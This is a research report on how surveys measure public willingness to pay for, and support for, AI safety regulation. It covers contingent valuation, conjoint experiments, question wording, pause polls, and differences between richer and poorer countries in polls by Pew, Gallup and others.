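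People who refuse to pay for a policy may be protesting rather than placing a low value on it. A well-paid engineer who wants AI companies to bear the cost of a law might vote no at any price, even if she values the law highly. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people vote yes at $20, 300 vote no because it costs too much, and 200 vote no in protest. Support is 50% if the protesters are counted and 62.5% if they are excluded. Researchers can ask people why they refused, but they have no agreed rule for deciding who is protesting, so they should publish both figures. Some researchers add a response for people who support the policy but can't or won't pay for it. An office cleaner who supports the law but has only $10 left at the end of the month could choose that response instead of voting no, so analysts wouldn't count her as an opponent.

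The payment method named in the question also affects people's answers. Many people don't pay income tax, so a law funded by it would cost them nothing. In a country where most workers are outside the tax system, a large majority could support such a law without being willing to pay anything. Sales taxes reach more people, but anyone can pay less by buying less. Voluntary donations are worse, because a person can say yes to get the scheme started and then let others pay. Johnston and colleagues found no single best method. They recommend a payment that is realistic, familiar and binding on as many respondents as possible, and mention that several studies have used an unavoidable rise in the cost of living. Testing two methods on random halves of the sample would show how much the choice matters.

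### Costs that people don't see

If a survey doesn't state a policy's cost, respondents imagine one, and the cost they imagine depends strongly on the policy's form. Jiang and colleagues showed this with four electricity policies that would each cut emissions by 20%: a tax on consumers, a tax on power plants, a market in pollution permits, and a standard limiting each plant's emissions rate. The standard had the most support, while 27% of respondents supported the tax on power plants and only 14% supported the tax on consumers.

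Since every policy had the same effect on pollution, the preference for standards must have come from something else. Respondents most often mentioned the effect on electricity bills (70% did), and they expected standards to raise bills less than taxes would. The environmental economists whom Jiang and colleagues surveyed expected standards to raise bills more than market-based policies would. A tax encourages the plants that can cut pollution most cheaply to make the largest cuts, whereas a standard also forces expensive cuts at other plants, which customers may end up paying for.

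People also wanted less protection when they could see that they were paying for it. The average respondent chose to cut emissions by 13% under a standard, but by only 1 to 2% under a consumer tax.

A three-minute video explaining how companies pass taxes on to customers raised support for the consumer tax and lowered support for the producer tax, cutting the gap between them from 13 points to 2. It also lowered support for standards, so some of the original support for standards depended on beliefs about who would pay.

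Many AI safety rules are standards too. California's SB 53, for example, puts its duties on developers, and a respondent may well assume that developers will bear the cost. Jiang and colleagues didn't ask about AI, so their percentages don't apply to AI rules, but their results are a good reason not to treat support for a rule on companies as willingness to pay higher prices. A survey can avoid this problem by stating the cost to the household or asking respondents what they expect it to be.

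### Taking a policy apart

Conjoint experiments randomly vary each part of a policy description so that researchers can tell which parts affect people's choices. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, by Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, sets out the approach that many political scientists now use. In a survey about AI, respondents might choose between two laws that differ in whether they require outside testing, who enforces them and what they cost, then repeat the task with new pairs.

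Researchers usually report a feature's average effect on whether respondents choose a law. They assign features at random, so laws that require testing and laws that don't are otherwise alike on average. If respondents choose 58% of the laws that require testing and 42% of those that don't, requiring testing raises a law's chance of being chosen by 16 percentage points.

A law with testing can win most pairs even if most people dislike testing, so 58% isn't necessarily the share of people who want it. Suppose 30% of people always choose the law that requires testing. The other 70% mildly dislike testing but care more about other features, so they choose the law with testing in 45% of the pairs where only one law has it. Testing then wins 61.5% of those pairs, although 70% of people would rather do without it. The average effect is a meaningful summary of many people's preferences, as *Using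 Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2023) argues, but it doesn't measure how many people favor testing. Estimating the effect separately for different groups would help to reveal such a split.

To turn the effect into money, the laws must also vary in cost. A statistical model then gives each law a score by adding up the coefficients of its features, and a higher score makes people more likely to choose it. The price comes from a ratio:

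willingness to pay = −(coefficient on safety) ÷ (coefficient on cost)

Suppose testing adds 0.60 to the score and each extra dollar a month takes away 0.03. Willingness to pay is then 0.60 ÷ 0.03 = $20 a month, the extra cost that cancels the benefit of testing. In a logit model, the most common kind, 65% of people would choose a law with testing over an otherwise identical law without it if both cost the same. That share would fall to 50% if the law with testing cost $20 a month more, and to 35% if it cost $40 more.

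In this formula, income can also change willingness to pay without changing how much people like safety. If testing adds the same 0.60 for poorer respondents but each dollar of cost subtracts 0.12, they would pay $5 for testing.

Dividing by the cost coefficient is risky when that coefficient is close to zero. If respondents hardly notice the cost and the coefficient is −0.001, the formula gives an implausible $600 a month, probably because they didn't take the payment seriously. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing a wide range of costs beforehand, and they should report the uncertainty in estimated willingness to pay as well as in the coefficients.

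A conjoint experiment can rank people's priorities, but it can't estimate their willingness to pay unless it includes a cost or income feature. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment on AI rules has no such feature.

### A price for safety in eight countries

In spring 2025, Adserà and colleagues ran a choice experiment online in Argentina, China, India, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Africa and the United States, usually with about 2,000 people per country. Each person chose between two imaginary societies eight times. The societies varied in seven ways: the respondent's own income, average income, inequality, whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead, public health care, free elections, and safety.

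Safety here meant whether people were rarely, occasionally or frequently afraid to walk alone in their neighborhood at night, so it concerns crime and violence, not AI. The researchers asked respondents how many days in 100 each word stood for, which let them convert the answers to numbers.

The price of safety is the effect of safety divided by the effect of income. The formula has no minus sign because the payment took the form of income, which people want more of. In the United States, 50 more safe days in 100 raised a society's chance of being chosen by 28.7 percentage points, or 0.574 points for each safe day. Extra income equal to the national average raised it by 21.0 points. One safe day was worth 0.574 ÷ 21.0 = 2.7% of average monthly income, or $164. The table gives the results for all eight countries, with dollars adjusted for local prices.

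| Country | Value of one more safe day in 100, % of average monthly income | In dollars a month |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2.9% | $435 |
| United States | 2.7% | $164 |
| India (urban) | 2.5% | $50 |
| Mexico | 2.0% | $45 |
| Argentina | 2.0% | $29 |
| China (urban) | 1.8% | $25 |
| Philippines | 1.7% | $27 |
| South Africa | 1.6% | $38 |

In dollars, Singaporeans valued safety 17 times as highly as urban Chinese respondents did. As a share of income, the highest country's valuation was less than twice the lowest's. The two richest countries ranked highest on both measures. Average income in the study was nearly ten times as high in Singapore as in the Philippines, and the dollar value placed on safety was 16 times as high, which implies an income elasticity of about 1.2. But two countries are weak evidence for an elasticity, and Singaporeans cared unusually strongly about safety.

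The experiment also varied income at random, which comparisons between real countries can't do. Safety had about the same effect on choices at low and high imaginary incomes. But people gave up about 1% of average income for a safe day when their imaginary income was low, and typically 2 to 3% when it was high. They gave up more at high incomes because extra money mattered less to them, which is the mechanism behind Jones's models.

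The prices are less certain than they look in the table. When only each respondent's first pair of societies is used, the price in the Philippines rises from 1.7% to about 4.2% of average income, mainly because income had little more than a quarter of its usual effect. The estimate from one pair is imprecise, but it shows how much a price can change with the income effect.

Adserà and colleagues' results are stated preferences in the usual sense, because nobody moved to a safer society or lost any pay, although the paper calls them revealed preferences. Respondents also judged an outcome rather than a policy. A version of the survey for AI could replace fear of walking at night with the chance of a serious AI accident, but it would not show whether people trust a law to lower that chance.

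### What spoils comparisons between countries

People in different countries use the same scale differently. Ipsos' *When Difference Doesn't Mean Different* (2026) reports that satisfaction scores for banks are typically low in Asian markets, high in Latin America and the United States, and in between in Europe. Such gaps may reflect how people answer surveys as well as how good the banks are. The scale's labels also affect answers. In experiments described in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017), people gave more extreme answers when the ends of the scale were opposites, such as Australian and Chinese, than when the scale ran from low to high. The best way to guard against these differences is to compare choices instead of scores, or to compare how AI regulation ranks against other issues within each country.

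The way analysts treat "don't know" answers can reverse a comparison between countries. Suppose 45% of people in one country support an AI law, 25% oppose it and 30% don't know. In another, 55% support it, 40% oppose it and 5% don't know. An analyst who drops the undecided reports 64% support in the first country and 58% in the second, although a larger share of people in the second support the law. Reporting shares of the whole sample avoids this problem. When a survey asks people to vote on a policy with a stated price, counting the undecided as opposed is usually reasonable, since Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that such people tend to vote no if they aren't offered a "don't know" option.

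Translation can change the meaning of a survey question. In French, for example, "regulation" can be translated as *réglementation*, which means a body of rules, or *régulation*, which can also mean keeping something in balance. A second translator can expose such shifts by translating the questionnaire back into the original language. Interviews in which people explain what they took a question to mean are better, and researchers need to hold them in every country surveyed.

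Online panels miss people who are poor, rural or rarely online. Adserà and colleagues covered only urban residents in China and India. When they reweighted their samples by age, gender and education, the price of safety fell from 1.7% to 1.4% of average income in the Philippines and rose from 2.5% to 2.8% in India. Weighting can't recover the views of people the panel never reached. Even in the United States, Jiang and colleagues found 5 to 15 points more support for environmental policies among volunteers on Prolific, an online research platform, than in a sample recruited at random. Adjusting for differences such as age and politics closed between half and all of the gap.

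Some panels also attract careless or fraudulent respondents. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* traces an apparent effect to such answers because the effect vanished on a larger, better panel. The paper concludes that attention checks don't fully solve the problem. Random sampling is the best remedy, with face-to-face interviews in places where many people can't read or get online.

The choice of exchange rate matters when survey answers are in money. Adserà and colleagues took 40,000 rupees as the average monthly income in urban India. That was about $470 at the spring 2025 market rate of roughly 85 rupees to the dollar, or nearly $2,000 when adjusted for India's lower prices. The value of a safe day there is therefore about $12 at the market rate or $50 at the adjusted rate. The adjusted figure is the better guide to what people give up, but the market rate matters if the money has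 to buy something abroad, such as foreign testing equipment.

Researchers also have to choose whether to report willingness to pay in dollars or as a share of income. If a household with $4,000 a month would pay $20 for an AI safety law and one with $400 a month would pay $4, the richer household would pay five times as many dollars but a smaller share of its monthly income (0.5% compared with 1%). The average income elasticity of willingness to pay between these two households is about 0.7.

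## What people say they would give up for safer AI

No published survey seems to have told people how much money AI safety regulation would cost them and asked whether they would pay it. Two searches of the research archive arXiv and three of the wider web found no contingent valuation surveys or choice experiments that put a price on AI safety or its regulation. The searches didn't cover what customers pay for safer AI products. Pollsters have instead asked about other sacrifices, such as slower progress, losing a lead to China, or forgone jobs and profits. People in rich countries usually choose safety over these, but how many do so depends heavily on the question.

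### Money

The existing monetary estimates come from models. Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner acting for humanity would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction. Jones calculates a value of $100,000 per person for avoiding a 1% risk. We can't tell from either figure whether a typical household would vote for an AI law that cost it $5 a month.

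Some experiments on AI use a suitable method but don't include a monetary cost. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, for example, the proposals varied only in whether they prioritized safety or innovation, relied on public oversight or company self-regulation, and set national or international rules.

*Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* is a registered plan for an experiment on how much accuracy British adults would give up for other features. Respondents choose between two options six times, and a seventh task repeats the first with the options swapped to check consistency. The results could show, for example, how many extra false alarms people would accept in return for some other feature. The experiment concerns the design of one public service rather than a law. Still, measuring trade-offs in errors rather than money would be useful for comparing countries, since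 it needs no exchange rate and doesn't depend on what respondents can afford.

### Slower progress

Most people put safety before speed when a survey asks only whether they agree. In a late-2025 poll of 1,928 UK adults, 89% agreed that safety should come first when companies release AI products (Global Government Forum, *Great public expectations*). In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered US voters, most said that protecting the public should take priority over promoting innovation (Balara, 2026). A six-country survey also found that citizens were much less enthusiastic than governments about looser rules (AlgoSoc, *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?*, 2025).

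Support is lower when the proposal is to pause AI development. The polling firm Public First surveyed people in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain for the news organisation Politico. It polled more than 2,000 people in each country on 13–15 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax (2026). Respondents could say that AI is already good enough, so further development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because it will bring significant benefits. Across the six countries, between 45.1% and 50.8% chose the pause, and between 30.6% and 39.8% chose to continue.

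Pausing was more popular than continuing in all six countries, but it didn't have a clear majority in any of them. Support was highest in the UK, where it was above 50% by less than the margin of error, and lowest in Germany. However, *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, says that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want a pause.

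In the United States, 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Donald Trump's 2024 voters were almost evenly split (44% to 40%), while Kamala Harris's voters favored a pause by 58% to 28%. The Blaze complains that the results weren't broken down by age, gender or "financial class", so it's unclear whether richer and poorer Americans answered differently.

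The poll's timing probably raised support. On 8 September, an Anthropic employee resigned and publicly warned that AI could escape human control. The heads of several leading AI companies then called for slower development or stronger safeguards. Public First started polling five days later. Nobody can tell how much of the support will last, because there was no earlier round of the same questions.

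The pause question also has no option for slowing AI development, so people who wanted that had to choose between a pause and carrying on, or say they didn't know. That could be a lot of people. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll from the same month, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The pause question doesn't mention a law either, so some supporters of a pause may have had in mind a voluntary agreement between companies.

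Two earlier polls show how much the wording of such questions might matter. In 2023, after technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause on some AI research, the pollster YouGov found 58% to 61% support, depending on the wording. The research group Rethink Priorities tried to make the question more neutral and found 51% support. It mentioned that other leaders disagreed, and it said that "some" leaders had signed, where one YouGov version gave the number as more than 1,000. Mentioning the disagreement may not explain the lower support, because one YouGov version also included a statement of opposition and still found 60%.

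### How a question can raise support for rules

The most detailed American poll on these trade-offs comes from the AI Policy Institute, a research and advocacy group, which ran it for its own report. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of every question, and the table shows six of the questions.

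| Proposal | Cost or objection mentioned | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety guardrails rather than no regulation | None | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for AI developers | Costly compliance for companies, slower development | 70% | 14% | 17% |
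| A formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Government safety testing | Too much government influence, slower American AI development | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | Slower progress while China continues, foreign influence | 55% | 26% | 19% |

The wording of the guardrails question helps to explain its 78%. It describes the guardrails as preventing AI from "being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control". The alternative it offers is to leave AI systems unregulated and hold only their users responsible for illegal activity, which few people would choose whatever they thought of a particular law. The question also names no drawback to the guardrails, although *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's report on the poll, says that its central questions presented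 regulation "with the counterargument attached".

All the questions that mention a drawback got less support, but the drawback may not be the reason, because the questions also describe different policies. Three of them are about testing or reviewing models before release and mention slower development or innovation in similar terms, yet support ranges from 59% to 71%. The stated benefits differ more. In the question with 59% support, the argument for testing is that it would help the government "catch serious risks". In the question with 71% support, the argument is that it would prevent "large-scale harm" and stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology.

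Answers depend even more on the alternatives offered. The institute asked twice, in almost identical words, about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's. Americans preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. About two-thirds of the ban's supporters in the first question therefore did not choose it when the alternative was guardrails, so it would be a mistake to quote the 63% as the share of Americans who want to stop AI progress.

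Australian results show the same effect. In the *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) from Minderoo, a foundation that campaigns for safer AI, the most popular choice was a balanced approach that keeps people safe and allows innovation. When the pollsters removed that option, 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones.

The institute also asked voters whether they agreed with three statements, and between 82% and 86% agreed with each. One statement asserts that there is "a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and then says Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. Someone who doubts the risk but favors congressional oversight can't answer accurately. People who tend to agree with almost any statement will also raise these figures.

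The majorities remain despite all this. Even the least popular of the six proposals has twice as many supporters as opponents after respondents read that America could slow down while China carries on. But the poll can't show precisely how many people want safety at the expense of progress.

### Falling behind other countries

In a poll of 2,702 registered US voters on 3–7 April 2026, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead in AI to China, which American opponents of strict rules often argue would happen. The polling firm Change Research ran the poll, and its head of product, Swartz (2026), reported the results in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less keen than other voters, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. The article names no outside sponsor and gives neither the percentages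 nor the exact question, so it is hard to know how large the majority was or how much the wording contributed.

The firm had asked 2,299 voters a similar question in March 2025. Most wanted stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive globally, and in that survey Swartz reports majorities across the parties. The two surveys asked about different trade-offs, so comparing them wouldn't show whether Republicans had changed their minds.

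Because the 2026 question includes the word "potentially", how much it asks voters to give up depends on how likely they think it is that safety rules would make America lose its lead. Voters who pick stricter rules could be agreeing to give up very little, if they think the chance is 5%, or a lot, if they think the loss is nearly certain.

Most voters who chose regulation in the 2025 survey also wanted America to stay ahead in AI and wanted to slow China's AI development. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 71% said that keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage mattered more than giving developers freedom to innovate, while 17% preferred the latter. Perhaps many voters don't believe they have to choose between regulation and staying ahead. When the institute described the conflict between these goals at length in a question on international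 standards, 49% of Republicans supported the standards and 33% opposed them.

Public First found that 53% of adults in both Canada and the UK would prioritise AI safety even if other countries gained a technological advantage, Digi24 reports. By contrast, nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States shouldn't fall behind in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so Canadians and Britons may feel their countries have less of a lead to lose.

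Some people may refuse to let their country fall behind in AI because they care about safety. They might fear that a rival country would build the same systems less carefully or use them in a war, yet the poll results count them as choosing the lead over safety. The lead is also a public good for the country that has it, so these questions measure whether people would trade one shared benefit for another, not what they would give up from their own budgets.

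### Jobs and profits

A survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries comes closer to measuring how demand for rules falls as people have to give up more for them. Researchers at four European and South Korean institutions designed the survey, which Buzzelli and Sacchi describe in the online magazine Social Europe (2026). It covered the United States, South Korea, the UK, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The article gives the survey's dates as spring 2024 in one place and 2024 to 2025 in another, both well before the alarm of September 2026.

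Respondents first said whether they supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, which produces text and images. Support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the UK. The question did not mention anything people would have to give up in return for this regulation.

The survey then asked how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers, in three scenarios:

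| What happens when AI replaces workers | Demand for strict rules |
|---|---|
| Firms make no extra profit | Highest |
| Firms make higher profits | Lower |
| New jobs appear as well | Lowest |

New jobs reduced the strictness people wanted more than higher profits did. In the scenario with new jobs, it fell below the level counted as moderate regulation in every political group except the left, where it stayed only slightly above. Ideology was the strongest predictor of the personal characteristics Buzzelli and Sacchi examined, with people on the left wanting stricter rules, but the scenario mattered at least as much.

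The results suggest that people are less keen on regulation when layoffs raise profits, even though profits might be expected to make them angrier about the layoffs. This fits the idea that people weigh what a rule would sacrifice. A strict rule sacrifices little if replacing workers earns nobody anything. If replacing them raises profits, the rule sacrifices those profits, and if it creates jobs, the rule sacrifices jobs, which more people would miss.

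Another explanation fits the third scenario equally well. New jobs make the layoffs less harmful, so people may want less regulation because there is less harm to prevent, not because they would have to give up too much. To separate the two explanations, a survey would have to hold the number of people left without work constant while varying what everyone else would give up under the rule.

Support for strict workplace rules was among the highest in the UK and the US, and tended to be lower in South Korea, Denmark and Norway. Buzzelli and Sacchi suggest that people accept looser rules where unemployment insurance is more generous. If so, a welfare state partly substitutes for AI regulation, at least where the harm is a lost wage. It can't substitute for rules meant to prevent an engineered pandemic, which is a reason to be careful about applying these results to safety rules like those in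 California's SB 53.

### Would respondents bear the cost themselves?

Choosing safety over progress expresses a preference, and sometimes a willingness to make a sacrifice. If a pause in AI development delayed better medicines or higher wages, people would lose something even if the pollster never mentioned money.

Answers are hard to compare because respondents imagine very different costs. Suppose three people each live on $60,000 a year and all support a one-year pause. The first expects AI to raise her income by 1% a year, so the pause would leave her about $600 a year worse off from then on. The second expects 0.1%, or about $60 a year. The third expects AI to take his job, so he thinks the pause would save him money. All three give the same answer, but only the first has shown she would give up about $600 a year, and the third may be unwilling to pay anything.

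The third kind of respondent is probably common. In the Politico poll, people were more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs than to create them. Many also had little convenience to lose, because in every country except Spain a third or more rarely or never used AI. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told Politico that most people hadn't felt the benefits of AI but had heard frightening stories about its future. He expects fear to fade as people gain experience with AI. If he is right, people will feel they have more to give up in a pause, and support for one should fall even if they value safety as much as they do now.

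Other polls mention a cost to someone other than the respondent. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 70% supported cybersecurity requirements despite a warning about costly compliance for AI companies. Respondents have no reason to object to this cost if they expect companies to absorb it, as many Americans seem to with pollution standards.

These polls can also understate willingness to pay. Someone who thinks a pause would be a disaster might still pay $30 a month for outside testing of powerful models. The polls would count her as choosing progress over safety because they didn't offer a less drastic way of getting safety.

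Worry is an equally poor guide to what people would pay. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026, 27% said it was likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two issues. That is more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. Jones's model implies that someone who really expected extinction should be willing to give up most of what they have for a law that would prevent it. These voters may have answered casually a question they had never considered, or they may think the danger is distant or doubt that any government could stop it. A survey that asked how much people would pay for such a law could not distinguish these explanations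 unless it also asked how likely they thought the law was to work.

### Few poorer countries

The Politico poll and the 11-country survey together covered 13 countries, all of which the World Bank classes as high-income. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* reviews surveys mainly from North America and Europe, and warns against generalising its findings to other regions. Lundgren and Tallberg did include India, but participants in their experiment choose between safety and innovation without being told how much of either they would lose.

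Pollsters would have to rewrite the rich-country questions for use in poorer countries. Falling behind in AI means little to someone whose country has no leading AI company, and slower progress could mean a longer wait for cheap medical advice from AI in a district without a doctor. The scenarios about layoffs and profits fit economies where firms employ most workers, but in many poorer countries most people work for themselves or without a contract.

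Questions that give the price in local money would work better across countries. Adserà and colleagues have asked people in urban India, Mexico, the Philippines and South Africa to trade income for safety from crime, so researchers could ask the same people to trade income for safer AI.

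## How richer and poorer countries differ

Few surveys in poorer countries have measured what people would give up for safer AI, so comparisons with rich countries rely mainly on how worried people are, whether they agree that AI needs regulation, and what they would prioritize. The gap is large for expected job losses and for the choice between safety and innovation, but much smaller for general concern and for agreement that AI needs regulation.

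### Expected harm and general concern

The broadest comparison by income comes from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 18 high-income and 18 middle-income countries in the first half of 2026. The table gives the median across the countries in each group.

| | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs within 20 years | 55% | 36% |
| Not sure how AI will affect jobs | 22% | 34% |
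| Expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 40% | 31% |
| More excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |
| Have heard nothing about AI | 9% | 28% |

These questions measure worry and awareness. Pew didn't ask whether AI needs rules.

People in countries with higher GDP per person are generally more likely to expect AI to cause job losses and increase inequality. Fewer people expect job losses in Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, which are among the poorest countries in the survey, than in Australia or the United States. Singapore is an exception. On inequality, 46% of Americans expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, compared with 13% of Colombians.

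A small part of the difference on jobs comes from people who aren't sure. Without them, the share expecting fewer jobs is about 71% in the typical high-income country and 55% in the typical middle-income one, which narrows the gap from 19 points to about 16. The adjusted figures are approximate because the medians may come from different countries.

General concern about AI follows national income much less closely. In an earlier survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, about half of adults were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Greece and Brazil, which is much poorer than the other four. South Korea, a rich country, had the lowest share, at 16%.

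South Korea also shows why questions about job losses and questions about concern give different results. The Pew Research Center reports that in 2026 around seven in ten or more South Koreans expected AI to destroy jobs, yet 61% were equally concerned and excited about AI and another 21% were mainly excited. Someone can expect AI to cost jobs and still think it will do more good than harm. Expecting job losses is therefore a poor measure of concern, and a worse measure of support for restricting AI.

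### Agreement and priority in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg measured attitudes to regulation itself in three high-income countries (Germany, the UK and the US) and four middle-income ones (Brazil, China, India and South Africa). They surveyed 14,239 people through online panels in December 2025. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation and compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

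The proposals varied in aim (safety or innovation), author (governments or firms) and reach (national or international). Before each set of three proposals, respondents read a short text on the benefits and dangers of AI in the area the set covered. The text on workplaces, for example, mentioned productivity and lost jobs.

Across all seven countries, aiming at safety instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points, about four times the effect of having governments write the rules or of making the rules international. The 12.5-point figure understates how often people chose safety over innovation, because both proposals had the same aim in roughly 43% of pairs. It implies that when the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time.

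The next table gives the results by country. The last three columns show effects, in percentage points, on a proposal's chance of being chosen. A minus sign means people preferred the alternative.

| Country | Agreement that AI needs regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
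| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| China | 5.59 | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Average agreement with AI safety regulation is similar in the three high-income countries (5.4) and the four middle-income countries (5.2), on a scale where 4 is neutral. But people in the high-income countries give safety much higher priority. When people chose between two proposals, the effect of aiming at safety averaged 20 points in the high-income countries and 7 in the middle-income countries. If only one proposal aimed at safety, it won about 69% of the time in the UK, 53% in India and 51% in China.

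The small effects in India and China could be due to chance, since neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. But chance almost certainly doesn't explain the gap between them and the richer countries, because the 95% confidence intervals reach only about 6 points for India and 3 for China, far below the British and German figures.

Inattention doesn't explain the difference either. More than half of Indian respondents failed an attention check, compared with 38% of British respondents. But even if everyone who failed had chosen at random, the effect among attentive respondents would be about 6 points in India and 36 in the UK.

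China ranks first in agreement that AI needs regulation but last in preferring safety to innovation. One reason is that people can want AI regulated for purposes other than safety. Chinese respondents strongly preferred rules made by governments, but they were nearly indifferent between rules that protect people and rules that promote the technology. Someone who wants the state to direct the growth of AI can fully agree, at 7 out of 7, that AI requires regulation.

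China also loses its first place once Lundgren and Tallberg adjust for income, age, education and several attitudes. Its average is then 0.3 points below Britain's instead of slightly above it. Income matters here because only 11% of the Chinese sample fell into the low-income group, compared with 54% of the British sample, and better-off respondents tend to agree more that AI needs regulation. Chinese respondents also rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to response style. The safety column is better evidence than the agreement column because it comes from forced choices between two proposals, which avoid that problem.

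This report defines AI safety regulation as regulation that is both public and aimed at preventing harm. Adding the second and third columns of numbers gives a rough measure of demand for that combination over self-regulation aimed at innovation. Adding them is reasonable because the features had little effect on each other. The total is about 27 points in the UK and Germany, 20 in the US, 12 in China, 11 in South Africa, 7 in Brazil and 5 in India. The high-income countries still come first, but China is no longer last. In South Africa and Brazil, people who want safety don't particularly want it from the government.

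These results come closest to testing the prediction that richer societies give safety more weight, but don't fully test it. Since the proposals stated no cost, Indian respondents who chose innovation may have imagined a much larger gain from it than German respondents did. The dangers described were lost jobs, biased policing and automated weapons, and demand for rules on the most powerful models might vary differently with national income.

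### Gallup's "worried West"

A newer survey divides countries more by region than by income. Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft, is asking about AI in about 140 countries and published results from the first 37 in September 2026. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern overall but worry was high in Western countries.

On average, 72% of respondents felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry, according to Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*. The seven rich Western countries in the survey dominated the ranking of the most worried: the United States, which came first, Britain, Ireland, Canada, New Zealand, Malta and the Netherlands. Germany and France weren't among the first 37 countries surveyed.

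Income alone can't explain how optimistic a country is about AI, since optimism also varies among rich countries. Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) reports that in Singapore, 83% of respondents expected AI to improve their daily lives and 77% expected it to help people in their country. In Israel, 69% expected each of these benefits.

Optimism about AI doesn't simply fall as income rises. It was highest in China and Vietnam, where more than 90% of respondents expected AI to improve daily life, and was high in much of East and Southeast Asia. It was low in the rich West, but also in some very poor countries, with Afghanistan, Malawi and Bangladesh among the least optimistic.

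The figures for the poorest countries are less reliable because Gallup asked these questions only of people who had heard of AI. In Malawi, 12% of adults had, or roughly 120 people in a sample of 1,000. The margin of error on their answers is at least 9 points, and they are probably more educated and urban than other Malawians.

People in the worried Western countries often expect AI to be good for them personally but less good for their country. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that, across all 37 countries, most people aware of AI expect it to improve their daily lives in 25, but most expect it to benefit their country in only 18. This difference matters for regulation because someone who finds a chatbot useful at work may still want a law against the damage it could do to other people.

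### Why Gallup and Pew seem to disagree

Gallup found that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. Pew also surveyed 37 places in 2026 (the 36 countries in its income comparison plus the West Bank and East Jerusalem). It named only Israel as having more people mainly excited than mainly concerned. These results are compatible because Gallup and Pew asked different questions.

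Pew asks people whether they are more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup tested a similar question, whether AI makes people "more hopeful or more worried", in 48 interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that many participants objected to the choice. One Indian woman said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Gallup therefore asks a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion.

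The following invented group of 100 people would produce both results:

| Feelings | People | Answer to Pew's question |
|---|---|---|
| Curious or happy, not worried | 50 | 15 more excited, 35 equally both |
| Curious and worried | 30 | 20 more concerned, 10 equally both |
| Only worried | 15 | 15 more concerned |
| None of these | 5 | No answer |

Gallup would report that 80% have positive feelings and 45% have negative ones. Pew would report that 35% are more concerned than excited and only 15% are more excited than concerned. Much of the difference comes from curiosity, which Gallup counts as positive but which doesn't necessarily mean excitement. Gallup's real averages of 72% and 41% add up to 113%, so at least 13% of respondents had both positive and negative feelings.

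The surveys also cover different people. Gallup leaves out people who haven't heard of AI, and its 37 countries include some poorer than any in Pew's.

The two surveys rank countries fairly similarly, even though their headlines give opposite impressions of whether the world is optimistic about AI. The United States and Canada are among the most worried in both, and Israel is unusually hopeful.

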